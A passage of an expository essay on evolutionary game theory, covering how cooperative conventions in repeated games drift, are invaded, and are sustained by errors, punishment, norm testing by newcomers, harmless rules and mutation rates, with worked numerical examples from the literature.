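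More forgiving strategies are neutral against the residents and can spread by drift, but a third strategy can make selection favor them. Suspicious tit for tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner. When it meets ordinary tit for tat, the two take turns defecting, and the tit-for-tat player scores about 8.9. A player of tit for two tats ignores the first defection, settles into cooperation and scores 17, as does an unconditional cooperator. If mutation keeps supplying a few suspicious players, the more forgiving strategies score slightly more than tit for tat and spread.

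This game has many neutrally stable strategies, but neutral mutants can make some of them vulnerable to invasion. Van Veelen (2012), in *Robustness against indirect invasions*, defined a strategy as robust if no chain of neutral mutants leads from it to a population that another strategy can invade. Van Veelen proved that every robust strategy belongs to a set that is stable as a whole. Chance can move the population around inside the set, but selection brings it back if it is pushed slightly outside. Tit for tat is not robust, because its neutral mutants include unconditional cooperators, which defectors can invade.

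No strategy in this game can pass the test. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) showed that if another round is likely enough, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. The proof applies generally to repeated games in which individual and collective interests conflict.

These paths also lead out of defection. *Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting* (van Veelen, 2007), an earlier version of the work, found that they generally exist towards both more and less cooperation. Suspicious tit for tat is neutral among permanent defectors, since neither ever cooperates first. It can spread by random drift, which then allows a strategy that cooperates for two rounds before copying its partner to invade. This strategy loses 1.9 against a defector but earns 17 against suspicious tit for tat, so it earns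 more than the residents once suspicious players exceed about 10% of the population.

More sophisticated strategies don't solve the problem. García and van Veelen's results cover strategies that can use the whole history of play, and for a strategy with a longer memory, there are more situations that never arise when it plays copies of itself. They concluded in 2018 that the level of cooperation depends less on how sophisticated the strategies are than on how new strategies arise. Their theorem guarantees that some sequence of mutants can displace the convention, but it doesn't give the probability that those mutants will appear in the right order. If the process that creates new agents rarely removes the instruction to retaliate, a convention can still last a long time.

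### Cycles in simulated populations

To see how often populations take these paths, *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012) simulated evolution without a fixed list of strategies. Mutants could play any strategy that a finite state automaton can represent. Such an automaton is a program with a limited number of internal states, each of which specifies a move and the next state for each move the partner might make. When partners were matched at random, the populations moved between cooperation and defection indefinitely, and defection was substantially more common.

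García and van Veelen's 2018 paper describes this kind of simulation. Every agent starts with a strategy of always defecting. In each generation the agents pair off at random and play, and the next generation copies them in proportion to their payoffs. Occasionally a mutation adds a state, deletes a state, changes a state's move or redirects a transition. The payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus one point per round, and δ is 0.75.

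Simulations like this always contain a few short-lived mutants, so to separate real transitions from noise, the researchers described each population by the most common strategies that together made up at least 90% of it. If a neutral mutant replaced one strategy and was then replaced by a strategy that earned more, they counted the whole sequence as one indirect invasion. They also wrote an algorithm that finds the best reply to any automaton, which let them check whether a common strategy was a Nash equilibrium. Large populations spent nearly all their time at such equilibria but still left them. Indirect invasions made up more than 80% of these departures when the population exceeded 500, and up to 100% when it reached 1,000.

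A harmful mutant, which earns less than the residents, can take over only by luck, and this becomes very unlikely in a large population. But takeovers by neutral mutants, as shown above, begin about equally often at any population size.

When van Veelen and colleagues added a small amount of assortment to the same simulations, so that agents met others with their own strategy more often than by chance, evolution favoured high levels of cooperation through conditional strategies. Groups are one source of assortment. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022), for instance, individuals interact in pairs within their own group.

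A calculation with the three familiar strategies suggests why a little assortment helps reciprocators invade a population of defectors. Suppose each agent meets a copy of its own strategy with probability α and otherwise meets someone at random. In a population of defectors, a rare player of tit for tat earns 20α − (1 − α). This is positive once α exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, so reciprocators no longer need a neutral mutant to spread first. Preventing defectors from invading a cooperative population takes much more assortment. At α = 5%, unconditional cooperators can reach about 67% of the population before a defector gains, compared with 63% without assortment. α must reach one third before defectors fail to gain even when everyone cooperates unconditionally. In this example, weak assortment does much more to shorten periods of defection than to prevent them.

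### Can errors restore stability?

Boyd and Lorberbaum's proof relies on situations that never arise. If players sometimes make mistakes, every situation arises occasionally, and a strategy that handles one badly scores lower. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) uses this to show that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable after all. The strategy must be a "strong perfect equilibrium" against itself, meaning that following it is the best response to another copy after every possible sequence of moves. Permanent defection and a modified version of tit for tat both meet this condition.

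Errors protect a convention only if its members gain by carrying out the prescribed response. Ordinary tit for tat doesn't meet this condition, since its players would do better to forgive a mistake than to retaliate. Errors therefore let unconditional cooperators spread among tit-for-tat players by selection instead of drift.

Sugden's rule with a restart meets this requirement, since a victim earns 1 point more by punishing an offence than by letting it pass. An unconditional cooperator among these residents loses that point whenever it fails to punish a partner's mistake. In a game that averages ten rounds, this happens about 9ε times, where ε is the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, the cooperator loses about 0.09 points out of roughly 20.

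A disadvantage of this size hardly matters in a small population. If agents reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, Traulsen and Hauert's formula for takeover probabilities gives one unconditional cooperator in a population of 100 about a 0.8% chance of taking over, compared with 1% under drift alone. In a population of 1,000, the chance falls from 0.1% to about 0.005%. If errors are ten times rarer, the population of 1,000 is as poorly protected as the population of 100 was at the original error rate. Rare errors can still protect a large population, but each one must lower the non-punisher's payoff enough for selection to outweigh chance. Errors must also remove non-punishers faster than mutation supplies them, which is easy only if mutation is rare.

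Some conventions make non-punishers lose much more per mistake. When a player of win-stay lose-shift accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 3 and so keeps defecting until another mistake or the end of the game. A mistake by the unconditional cooperator leads to the same result one round later. In either case, the unconditional cooperator loses about 25 points compared with a resident. At an error rate of 0.1%, it earns about 0.5 less than residents per game, while under Sugden's rule the gap is only 0.009. Win-stay lose-shift is therefore much harder to displace by drift. The drawback is that its players end up exploiting newcomers that meant only to cooperate.

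The benefit from errors also depends on the payoffs. *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* finds that mistakes can make some conditional cooperators stable, but only if the benefit of cooperation is neither too low nor too high relative to its cost. When the benefit is too low, players have little to lose by defecting. The upper limit may exist because retaliating after an accident wastes more when cooperation is very valuable, which again favours players that never retaliate.

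Boyd's result applies equally to cooperation and defection. Errors also protect a population of permanent defectors, because any member that would return an accidental act of help loses by doing so.

### When punishing has a cost

In the donation game, a player punishes its partner by withholding help, which saves the cost c. Punishing this way is harder in a group that produces something for all its members, because a member that stops contributing hurts cooperators and defectors alike. Groups therefore often use separate penalties aimed at individual offenders, such as fines, but imposing them lowers the punisher's own payoff. A member that contributes but never punishes avoids this loss while still benefiting from the cooperation, and is called a second-order free rider.

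When everyone cooperates, punishers never have to punish, so non-punishers do equally well and are neutral newcomers of the kind already described. When somebody defects, punishing lowers the punishers' own payoffs, so non-punishers do strictly better. Because mistakes trigger this punishment, they have the opposite effect here from the one they have under Sugden's rule.

Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game*, simulated 1,024 players who met in groups of five. Each could contribute one unit to a common pool, which the game multiplied by a factor r and divided equally among the five. Each player had one probability of contributing and another of punishing non-contributors, and mutation could replace either probability with a random number. Punishing a non-contributor lowered both players' payoffs.

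Without punishment, a player gets back r/5 of its own contribution, so it does better by contributing only if r is above 5. In Hintze and Adami's approximation, punishment lowers this threshold to 5(1 − βρ), where ρ is the share of punishers and β is the total fine on a defector when everyone else in its group punishes. If r = 4 and β = 0.8, a player does better by contributing as long as more than a quarter of the players punish.

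Once defectors are nearly gone, selection no longer keeps the share of punishers above a quarter. When punishment was effective and reduced the punisher's payoff only slightly, defectors almost vanished, and the probability of punishing began to drift because it no longer affected payoffs. Hintze and Adami point out that defectors can suddenly return if this probability drifts too low, and they expect periods of cooperation and defection to alternate near the critical value of r. A higher mutation rate keeps some defectors in the population, so punishment still has an effect, but it also raises the value of r at which cooperation becomes established.

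Retaliation is vulnerable if being ready to retaliate lowers a player's payoff, even when nobody has to do it. If remembering a partner's last move slightly reduced a player's payoff in every round, an unconditional cooperator would earn slightly more than a tit-for-tat player in a fully cooperative population. Unconditional cooperation would then spread by selection, and the population would lose its defence faster than it would by drift.

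### Punishing those who don't punish

An obvious answer to second-order free riding is to also punish those who fail to punish defectors. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested this idea in an early computer model, described in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). In each generation, 20 players each get four chances to defect. A defector gains 3 points, and every other player loses 1. Each of the others has some chance of seeing the defection, and any who see it may punish the defector, who then loses 9 points while the punisher loses 2.

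A strategy in this model consists of two numbers. Boldness is the highest risk of being seen that a player will accept when defecting, and vengefulness is the probability that the player will punish a defection it sees. Players that score well above average leave two offspring, and those that score well below average leave none. Mutation then makes small random changes to the offspring's strategies.

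Even modest vengefulness deters defection. If each of the other 19 players has an even chance of seeing a defection and punishes one in seven of those it sees, a defector can expect penalties of about 12 for a gain of 3. Boldness therefore fell sharply in all five of Axelrod's runs. Vengefulness then declined too, because punishing lowered a player's own score and brought no benefit in return. Once vengefulness was close to zero, boldness could rise again. After 100 generations, two runs had high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two had little of either, and one had a partial norm against defection. Axelrod concluded that the norm would eventually collapse.

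He then added a metanorm, a rule that players must punish anyone they see failing to punish a defection. As before, each punishment reduced the offender's payoff by 9 and the punisher's by 2. Punishing a defector now protected the punisher from being penalised. Vengefulness rose quickly, boldness fell, and all five runs established a norm against defection. Axelrod noted that this depended on enough vengefulness at the start.

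The result also depended on the length of the runs. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both models and ran them for much longer, using computing power Axelrod did not have in 1986. They confirmed his conclusion that the norm collapses without metanorms. But they found that even with metanorms and Axelrod's own parameters, the norm failed to prevent defection most of the time in the long run. Small changes to the parameters, or to assumptions Axelrod had made for convenience, could also reverse his results. Later replications have not all agreed on how often the norm fails or why.

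Galan and Izquierdo also explain why favourable starting conditions cannot protect the norm for ever. Mutation can eventually turn any combination of strategies into any other, so the share of time the population spends in each state doesn't depend on where it began. With 20 players, six binary digits per strategy and a 1% chance of changing each digit, one of Axelrod's runs contained only about 120 mutations, which was enough to show the norm taking hold but not how long it would last.

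The metanorm removes the advantage of not punishing only while there are defections to see. If everybody has stopped defecting, nobody can fail to punish, and a player with no vengefulness earns as much as a very vengeful one. Axelrod also made the critical assumption that players punish non-punishers exactly as readily as they punish defectors. If the two tendencies could evolve separately, a player could earn more by punishing defectors but not those who failed to punish them, and the problem would reappear one level up. Abreu's penal codes avoid this regress for players who work out the consequences of each move. They don't protect against drift, because a population that never has to punish can lose the instruction to do so without any member earning less.

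## How do newcomers learn about punishments they have not seen?

However long a newcomer watches a cooperating group, it may not know whether the members have kept the instruction to punish.

### Two explanations for the same record

Suppose a newcomer thinks the residents either all play tit for tat or all cooperate unconditionally. Under Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds between these possibilities by the ratio of the probabilities they give to what it observes. Cooperation in every round is certain under both, so the ratio is always 1 and the odds never change. If the newcomer starts out 30% confident that the residents never retaliate, it is still 30% confident after a thousand rounds.

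Newcomers can learn about punishments they have not seen by watching how residents respond to accidental defections. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, a newcomer watching a pair waits about 50 rounds on average for one of them to defect by accident. A tit-for-tat partner then retaliates 99% of the time, while an unconditional cooperator defects only 1% of the time, by mistake. After seeing one retaliation, the newcomer should lower the probability it gives to unconditional cooperation from 30% to less than 1%. If errors are ten times rarer, it waits about 500 rounds for the same evidence, so the convention is harder to learn when residents make fewer mistakes.

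A newcomer that learns by copying sees plenty of cooperation and no retaliation, so it joins as an unconditional cooperator unless it already tends to retaliate. This kind of copying keeps adding unconditional cooperators, whereas drift is as likely to remove them as to add them.

The newcomer can also find out by defecting. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, it could defect once, cooperate in the next round while it sees how its partner responds, and then decide what to do. Against tit for tat, this earns 18.3 instead of the 20 it would get by always cooperating. Against an unconditional cooperator, it can then defect for the rest of the game and earn 29.1. The test is worth making if the newcomer thinks the chance that its partner never retaliates is more than about 16%. If the alternative is grim trigger, one defection ends cooperation for good, and the required chance rises to 63%.

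That 63% applies to a newcomer with only one partner. If the newcomer will play ten residents in turn and expects them all to follow the same rule, it can use what it learns from the first with the other nine, so testing the threat is worthwhile even if the chance that it is empty is only about 15%. With a hundred partners, the required chance is under 2%. A newcomer that expects many partners therefore has good reason to test even a threat it thinks is almost certainly real.

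### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

A newcomer that decides not to test whether a violation is punished keeps its belief about the punishment, even if that belief is wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) analyses the case where every player may hold such untested beliefs. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct for every situation that arises in play. Beliefs about situations that never arise can be wrong, because no player observes anything that contradicts them. Nash equilibrium is stricter because each player's strategy must be a best response to what the others would actually do.

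In a population of 100 unconditional cooperators, each agent might believe that the other 99 play grim trigger. Each would then cooperate and see nothing that contradicts its belief, although it would earn 30 instead of 20 by defecting. The population is in a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, and the agents cooperate only because of their false beliefs. These beliefs could also differ: one agent might expect a single round of retaliation, while another might expect cooperation to end permanently.

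False beliefs can also keep a population in defection. Suppose everyone plays suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies its partner, and everyone believes that the others always defect. Each earns 0, although any of them could earn 17 by cooperating in every round. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* observes more generally that players often have little incentive to try alternatives, and may do worse than they would with more information.

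### Newcomers that experiment while they are young

Whether a false belief lasts depends on how often agents test it. In *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) studied this in a population with constant turnover. Each agent lives for a fixed number of periods, and in every period new agents replace the oldest ones. Agents meet at random, play a game once, and move on to new partners. They don't know their partners' ages or past experiences, and they learn only from their own games.

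A new agent starts with a prior belief about how others play. The prior can give most of the probability to one possibility, but it must give some to each of the others. The agent updates it by Bayes' rule and chooses its moves to maximise its discounted payoff over its whole life. It may therefore accept an early loss to learn something it can use later.

Impatient agents don't experiment, because they put little value on what they would learn. When lives are long, the steady states of such a population are self-confirming equilibria, and the false belief of the 100 cooperators could last indefinitely. As agents become more patient, the young experiment more, and Fudenberg and Levine proved that only Nash equilibria remain in the limit. Experiments take up a smaller share of a longer life, so most agents follow the convention at any time. For example, if each agent plays 100 games and tests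 the others in its first two, 2% of the population is testing at once.

The theorem covers finite games, so it doesn't strictly apply to a donation game that may always go on for another round, but its reasoning still holds. If patient newcomers keep arriving and each can test the threat of punishment with one defection, a population of unconditional cooperators cannot rely on that threat, because none of them would carry it out.

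### Lightning and the river

In a Nash equilibrium, agents can still hold some false beliefs about punishment. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, asked which of these beliefs survive when agents are patient. Their example is the second law of the Code of Hammurabi, which required an accused man to leap into the river. If he sank, his accuser took his house. If he escaped unhurt, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house.

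The law seems to rest on a belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. *Superstition and Rational Learning* asks why a society that could believe this would need such an elaborate procedure. Such a society could teach that lightning strikes criminals, which would deter crime just as well without judges or witnesses.

How newcomers learn about punishments they have not seen depends on who can test each belief and how often. In the paper's game, a suspect decides whether to commit a crime. If he does, a witness either accuses him or falsely accuses someone else. The accused goes into the river, and the witness is punished if the accused survives.

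Suppose that everybody drowns half the time, guilty or not, that punishment means a loss of 10, and that a crime or a false accusation brings a gain of 2. A suspect who expects the witness to tell the truth expects to lose 3 by committing a crime, so he doesn't commit one. A truthful witness expects to lose 5, because half of the guilty survive. If he believes that the innocent never drown, he expects to lose 8 by lying, so he tells the truth. In reality he would lose only 3 on average by lying. If witnesses discovered this, they would lie, and suspects would gain by committing crimes.

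Under the norm that lightning strikes criminals, a young man who values the next period at 99% of the present one can test the norm by committing a crime in any period. If lightning doesn't strike criminals, he gains 2 now and the equivalent of 198 later. If it always does, he loses 8. He should try a crime if he thinks there is more than a 4% chance that the norm is false. Most young people try one, see that lightning strikes regardless of guilt, and keep committing crimes.

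A witness has a chance to lie only after somebody else has committed a crime. If that happens to him once in a thousand periods, knowing the truth about the river is worth only about 0.2 to him in the future. Even if one lie would settle the question, he should try it only if he thinks there is at least a 58% chance that the superstition is false. Because few witnesses learn the truth, witnesses keep accusing the guilty, and the few young people who experiment with crime find that it leaves them worse off. Crime therefore stays rare, so witnesses continue to get few chances to experiment with lying.

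Fudenberg and Levine count how many steps off the path a learner must take to test a belief. Testing the belief that lightning strikes criminals takes one step, a crime. Testing the belief that the river exposes false accusers takes two, a crime and then a lie. Patient learners expose false beliefs that are one step off the path, but false beliefs two or more steps off can survive. The paper proves this only for games in which each player moves at most once, and only for some prior beliefs. The surviving beliefs are also fragile. If a fixed amount of crime occurs for other reasons, witnesses get regular chances to experiment with lying, and sufficiently patient witnesses eventually discover the truth.

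In a cooperative convention, a newcomer can test the belief that a partner will retaliate by defecting in any round, so that belief is one step off the path of play. Axelrod's metanorm depends on the belief that others will punish a member for failing to punish a defector. This belief is two steps off the path, because testing it takes a defection and then a failure to punish it. If the result extends to repeated games, a group could keep punishing defectors for fear of a second punishment that nobody would carry out. Members could then lose their willingness to enforce the metanorm by chance, without weakening the original norm, as long as defections stayed rare.

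### What the tests cost the residents

A newcomer can learn that a threat of punishment is real by defecting once, but this lowers its partner's payoff. If the newcomer tests tit for tat this way and then returns to cooperation, the pair loses 3.8 of the 40 points it could have earned. If it tests grim trigger once, the pair loses 38. If 5% of the agents are new and each makes one test, the average payoff falls by about 1% under tit for tat and about 10% under grim trigger. Where strangers rely on contagion, agents outside the pair also lose points.

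The tests also protect the convention against drift. An unconditional cooperator that meets a testing newcomer ends with a score of −7.3, because the newcomer learns that it can keep defecting. If 5% of agents are testing, unconditional cooperators earn about 1.3 points less per game than tit-for-tat players. A 1% error rate lowers their score by only 0.09 points under Sugden's rule. Selection therefore favors retaliation much more strongly when newcomers test the residents than when agents only make occasional errors.

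The first defection exposes an empty threat. If a newcomer defects among the 100 cooperators who wrongly expect grim trigger and meets no retaliation, it can exploit every later partner, and others can copy it. The convention may have lasted for years before then, but only because nobody had defected.

### Harmless rules as evidence of enforcement

A newcomer could learn about enforcement at less risk if the group also enforced rules that can be broken without hurting anyone. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call these "silly rules", as opposed to important rules, which directly benefit somebody. Their example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke. Ethnographers found no practical reason for much of this, but the group mocks the one man who uses bright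 feathers and makes unusually long arrows.

In their model, group members meet in pairs, and an outsider decides whether to break a rule at the expense of one of them, the victim. The other member is a bystander who either always punishes violations or never does. Punishers give up a small amount of payoff to signal their type, and the outsider complies only if it sees that signal. Members can thus learn how common punishers are without anyone carrying out a punishment. When an important rule applies, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not, so members benefit from belonging to the group only if more than half of them punish. A silly rule doesn't affect the victim's payoff, but it reveals just as much about the bystander.

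Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents for each combination of settings. In some groups, nine in ten interactions involved silly rules. These were added to the interactions involving important rules, which members encountered as often as in other groups. Members could leave at any time for a payoff of zero.

When 60% of members punished and everyone was confident of this, silly rules only reduced payoffs. When each signal lowered a punisher's payoff by 0.02, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their members. Ten signals lowered the payoff by 0.2, as much as a victim expects to gain from an important interaction.

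The researchers then made members less certain of their estimate that 60% were punishers, giving it only as much weight as two observations. One encounter with a non-punisher would lower an uncertain member's estimate to 40%, but a confident member's only to 59%. When signals took little effort, about 75% of the groups in which nine in ten interactions involved silly rules still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising. When only 40% of members were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up within a few time steps, while the others took longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count the faster breakup as a benefit, because members do better by leaving a group with so few punishers.

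In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, newcomers can infer from the enforcement of one rule that others are enforced, because each agent punishes either every violation or none. If an agent enforced a dress code but ignored theft, a newcomer that saw it punish dress code violations would wrongly expect it to punish theft. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open what happens when many artificial agents that ignore silly rules join a human group, as self-driving cars might on a highway. People might then have fewer chances to see whether others still enforce rules.

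### Practice at punishing

Agents can also learn how to punish from harmless rules. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, trained populations of 12 neural-network agents by reinforcement learning, in which agents adjust their behaviour to earn more reward. Eight agents at a time foraged for berries worth 4 points each. One colour of berry was poisonous, and 100 time steps after an agent ate one, the poison reduced the value of all its later berries to 1 point. This delay made it very hard for the agent to work out which berry had harmed it.

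Each agent could fire a beam at another, in which case it lost 20 points and its target lost 35. One condition had no rules. In another, an agent that ate the poisonous berry appeared to the others in a different colour, and whoever hit it with the beam gained 15 points overall instead of losing 20. The last condition kept this taboo and added an identical one on a harmless berry. Each of these punishments still lowered the group's total by 20 points, the value of five healthy berries.

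The agents learned to avoid the poison only with the taboo, which also increased the group's rewards, even after subtracting losses from punishment. The extra taboo raised the group's rewards further, but only in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant benefit in the fourth, fifth and sixth. With 15 populations in each condition, their test statistics correspond to differences of about 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations. The last difference is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

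Agents had to learn to punish before others had a reason to comply, and two taboos gave them more violations to practise on. Punishing works the same way whichever berry the offender ate, but agents must learn to avoid each taboo berry separately. In populations with only the important taboo, more punishment early in training was strongly correlated with less time spent poisoned later (−0.79). In populations with both taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant.

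Köster and colleagues also switched off learning and tested each agent in an otherwise empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents that had trained with the extra taboo were quicker to punish and more likely to avoid the poison, so the responses they had learned carried over to a new setting.

The experiment doesn't show how a newcomer would learn in an established group, because all the agents started learning together. Punishments rose at first and then became rarer as the agents stopped eating taboo berries. Even with the silly rule, an untrained agent that arrived late would have had few chances to practise punishing offenders. The environment also identified offenders and rewarded the agents that punished them, so those agents didn't face the uncertainty about who had broken the rule or the second-order free riding that real groups have to overcome.

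### Advice from one generation to the next

Previous members of a group can tell newcomers things they would otherwise have to learn by watching or testing. Schotter and Sopher studied this in a laboratory in *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Intergenerational Games* (2003). Two players each chose 1 or 2. If both chose 1, the first player received 150 and the second 50. If both chose 2, the payoffs were reversed, and if they chose differently, neither received anything. Each pair played once before a new pair replaced it. Players could see the full history and could leave their successors a recommendation with an explanation. They also received half of what their successor earned.

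Over 81 generations, the pairs coordinated 47 times, or 58%. Both players chose 2 in 17 of the first 24 generations, but this convention almost disappeared for about 40 generations before it returned. After a successful round, players nearly always advised their successors to continue, even when the convention favoured the other side. The successors followed about 70% of the advice. They followed it in 32 of the 62 cases where the advice conflicted with the best response to their own stated beliefs.

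From generation 52, the researchers ran two separate versions of the game. In one, players received advice but could see only the previous generation's play, and coordination changed little. In the other, players could see the whole history but received no advice, and they coordinated less than a third of the time. These results are less certain than the number of generations suggests, because each version produced only one history, in which every generation was influenced by the ones before it.

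The game also contained no threat of punishment, so its results show only that advice can help newcomers learn what to do when everyone follows the convention. Advisers could in principle also describe retaliation, which newcomers cannot learn about from a record of unbroken cooperation. But a newcomer would have to judge whether to believe them. Schotter and Sopher gave advisers a share of their successors' earnings, so they had a reason to give good advice. A resident that is about to play the newcomer, however, benefits from claiming that it would retaliate, whether or not it would.

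## What if new strategies and errors are not rare?

Newcomers that test the residents help preserve retaliation, as long as some of these newcomers are always present. Most evolutionary models of repeated games rule this out by assuming that new strategies arrive one at a time, and many also assume that mistakes are extremely rare. Both assumptions simplify the mathematics, but neither fits AI agents well.

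### A population that is nearly always uniform

Under the rare-mutant assumption, each mutant takes over or disappears before the next one arrives, so nearly everyone uses the same strategy at any time. Drew Fudenberg and Lorens Imhof showed in 2006 that such a population's history reduces to jumps between uniform states. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) describes the method. For each pair of strategies, the modeller calculates the fixation probability, the chance that a single mutant using one strategy takes over a population using the other. These probabilities determine how much time the population spends in each state.

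Suppose 100 agents play the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, and mutation can introduce tit for tat, unconditional cooperation or permanent defection. An agent compares its payoff with that of a random role model and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the role model's payoff minus the agent's own. An unconditional cooperator then takes over a population of tit for tat with probability 1/N, or 1%, because the two strategies earn the same payoff. A defector almost always takes over a population of unconditional cooperators, but almost never takes over a population of tit for tat. A single tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors about 0.5% of the time.

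If each mutant is equally likely to use either of the two absent strategies, about 200 mutants appear before unconditional cooperation replaces tit for tat. About two more appear before defection takes over, and then about 370 more before tit for tat returns. The population therefore defects about 65% of the time. The rare-mutant assumption became standard because simulating every agent's updates would take many orders of magnitude longer than this calculation.

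### How rare is rare enough?

*How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) shows that, for most games, the shortcut is accurate if the mutation rate is below 1/(N ln N), where N is the number of agents. The mutation rate is the chance that an updating agent adopts a new strategy instead of copying someone. The threshold is about 0.2% for 100 agents and 0.014% for 1,000. A neutral mutant takes roughly N ln N updates on average to take over or disappear, so below this rate, fewer than one new mutant appears on average in that time.

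Mutations must be much rarer in coexistence games, where each strategy does better when the other is common, because the two strategies can persist together for a time that grows exponentially with the population size N. The mutation rate has to be below e^(−N)/√N, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for 100 agents, which no real population could satisfy.

People also try new strategies too often for the shortcut to work. According to Tkadlec and colleagues, the rate in experimental games is far above the threshold.

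A higher mutation rate can change which strategies selection favours. In *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008) studied weak selection, where payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom. They found that at low mutation rates, a strategy has to do well against the others one at a time to be favoured. At high rates, every strategy is always present, so it has to do well against an equal mixture of them all. At any rate in between, the condition is a combination of these two.

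In the example, defection meets the low-rate condition because it gains a lot from unconditional cooperators. But against an equal mixture of strategies, defection averages 11 points and tit for tat averages 13. Together, the conditions imply that selection raises the share of defectors above one third only if fewer than about four mutants appear per generation of N updates.

### When mutation increases cooperation

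Tkadlec and colleagues simulated populations of 100 and 200 agents. Each agent's strategy consisted of its probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and its probability of cooperating after its partner defected. When mutations were rare, these populations cooperated little if the cost exceeded half the benefit. With mutation rates of 1% to 3%, populations of 100 cooperated much more, even when the benefit only slightly exceeded the cost.

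The effect occurs only within a range of mutation rates. When every update is a random draw, agents cooperate half the time. As the mutation rate falls from there, defectors at first exploit the variety of strategies, and cooperation drops almost to zero. Cooperation rises abruptly at a mutation rate of around 10% and is close to zero again at around 0.01%.

To find out why, Tkadlec and colleagues limited the strategies to permanent defection, unconditional cooperation and a generous tit for tat that forgives one defection in ten. The cost of cooperating was 70% of the benefit. At mutation rates between about 2.5% and 6%, most agents played generous tit for tat and about 90% of moves were cooperative. At rates below 0.4%, almost all agents defected almost all the time.

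Mutation helps cooperation in this model in two ways. In a defecting population, it keeps supplying reciprocators, which makes them more likely to become numerous enough to do well by meeting one another. In a cooperative population, it keeps supplying a few defectors, which prevent neutral drift towards leniency because they exploit unconditional cooperators more than they exploit reciprocators. When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced unconditional cooperation with a second copy of permanent defection, the population could no longer drift towards unconditional cooperation and then be invaded by defectors, and cooperation was high at every sufficiently low mutation rate.

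### Large populations with many mutants

Nowak extended this work to populations of up to 100,000 agents in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*. In each generation, every agent picks a random partner and the two play an endlessly repeated game. Each agent then either adopts a random new strategy or compares its payoff with that of another random agent, whose strategy it is more likely to copy if that agent earned more.

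In the simpler version of the model, a strategy gives a probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Nowak also tested strategies that use the last two rounds, which require sixteen probabilities. Each probability in a mutant's strategy is equally likely to be the lowest allowed value, the highest, or a random value between them. The lowest value, called the noise floor, is usually 0.0001, so even the most cooperative strategy defects on average once in 10,000 moves.

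In a detailed analysis of the donation game, Nowak set the cost at 95% of the benefit, which makes cooperation very hard to sustain. A population counted as cooperative from when its average payoff rose above 90% of the maximum until it fell below 70%. It counted as defecting from when the average fell below 10% until it rose above 30%. The table shows the results for 1,000 agents under strong selection.

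| Mutation rate | New strategies per generation | Where the population spends its time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0001 | Fewer than 0.1 | More in defection than in cooperation |
| 0.005 to 0.05 | 5 to 50 | Nearly all in cooperation |
| Above 0.05 | More than 50 | Nearly all in between |

When the rate of random replacement is above 0.05, it overwhelms selection, and no strategy can stay established. The population was cooperative more than 90% of the time at rates from about 0.0003 to 0.04. Populations of 100 also did best at an intermediate rate, around 0.014, but their peak was lower and narrower. At almost the same cost, with strategies that remember two rounds, the median payoff was 54% of the maximum for 100 agents, 97% for 1,000 and 99% for 10,000. When the cost reached 99% of the benefit, cooperation failed in populations smaller than about 2,500.

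The length of each spell helps to explain the difference. Under somewhat weaker selection, spells of defection lasted about 80,000 generations or more when mutations were rare, but a few hundred at a mutation rate of 0.005. In populations of 100, mutation also shortened spells of cooperation. In populations of 1,000, however, a rate of about 0.0003 extended them to roughly 50,000 generations, two and a half times as long as with very rare mutations. Nowak's explanation is that a large population can hold a diverse community of strategies, which slows the drift from reciprocity to unconditional cooperation.

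In the three-strategy example, with 1,000 agents and a mutation rate of 1%, about three defectors are present at any time. An unconditional cooperator loses 9 points more than a tit-for-tat player whenever it meets a defector. These losses keep unconditional cooperators at about 18% of the population, and chance typically moves their share only about 7 percentage points either way. Defectors spread only when that share is above 63%. With 100 agents and the same mutation rate, usually no defector is present, and chance moves the share by about 20 percentage points, so it can reach 63% much more easily.

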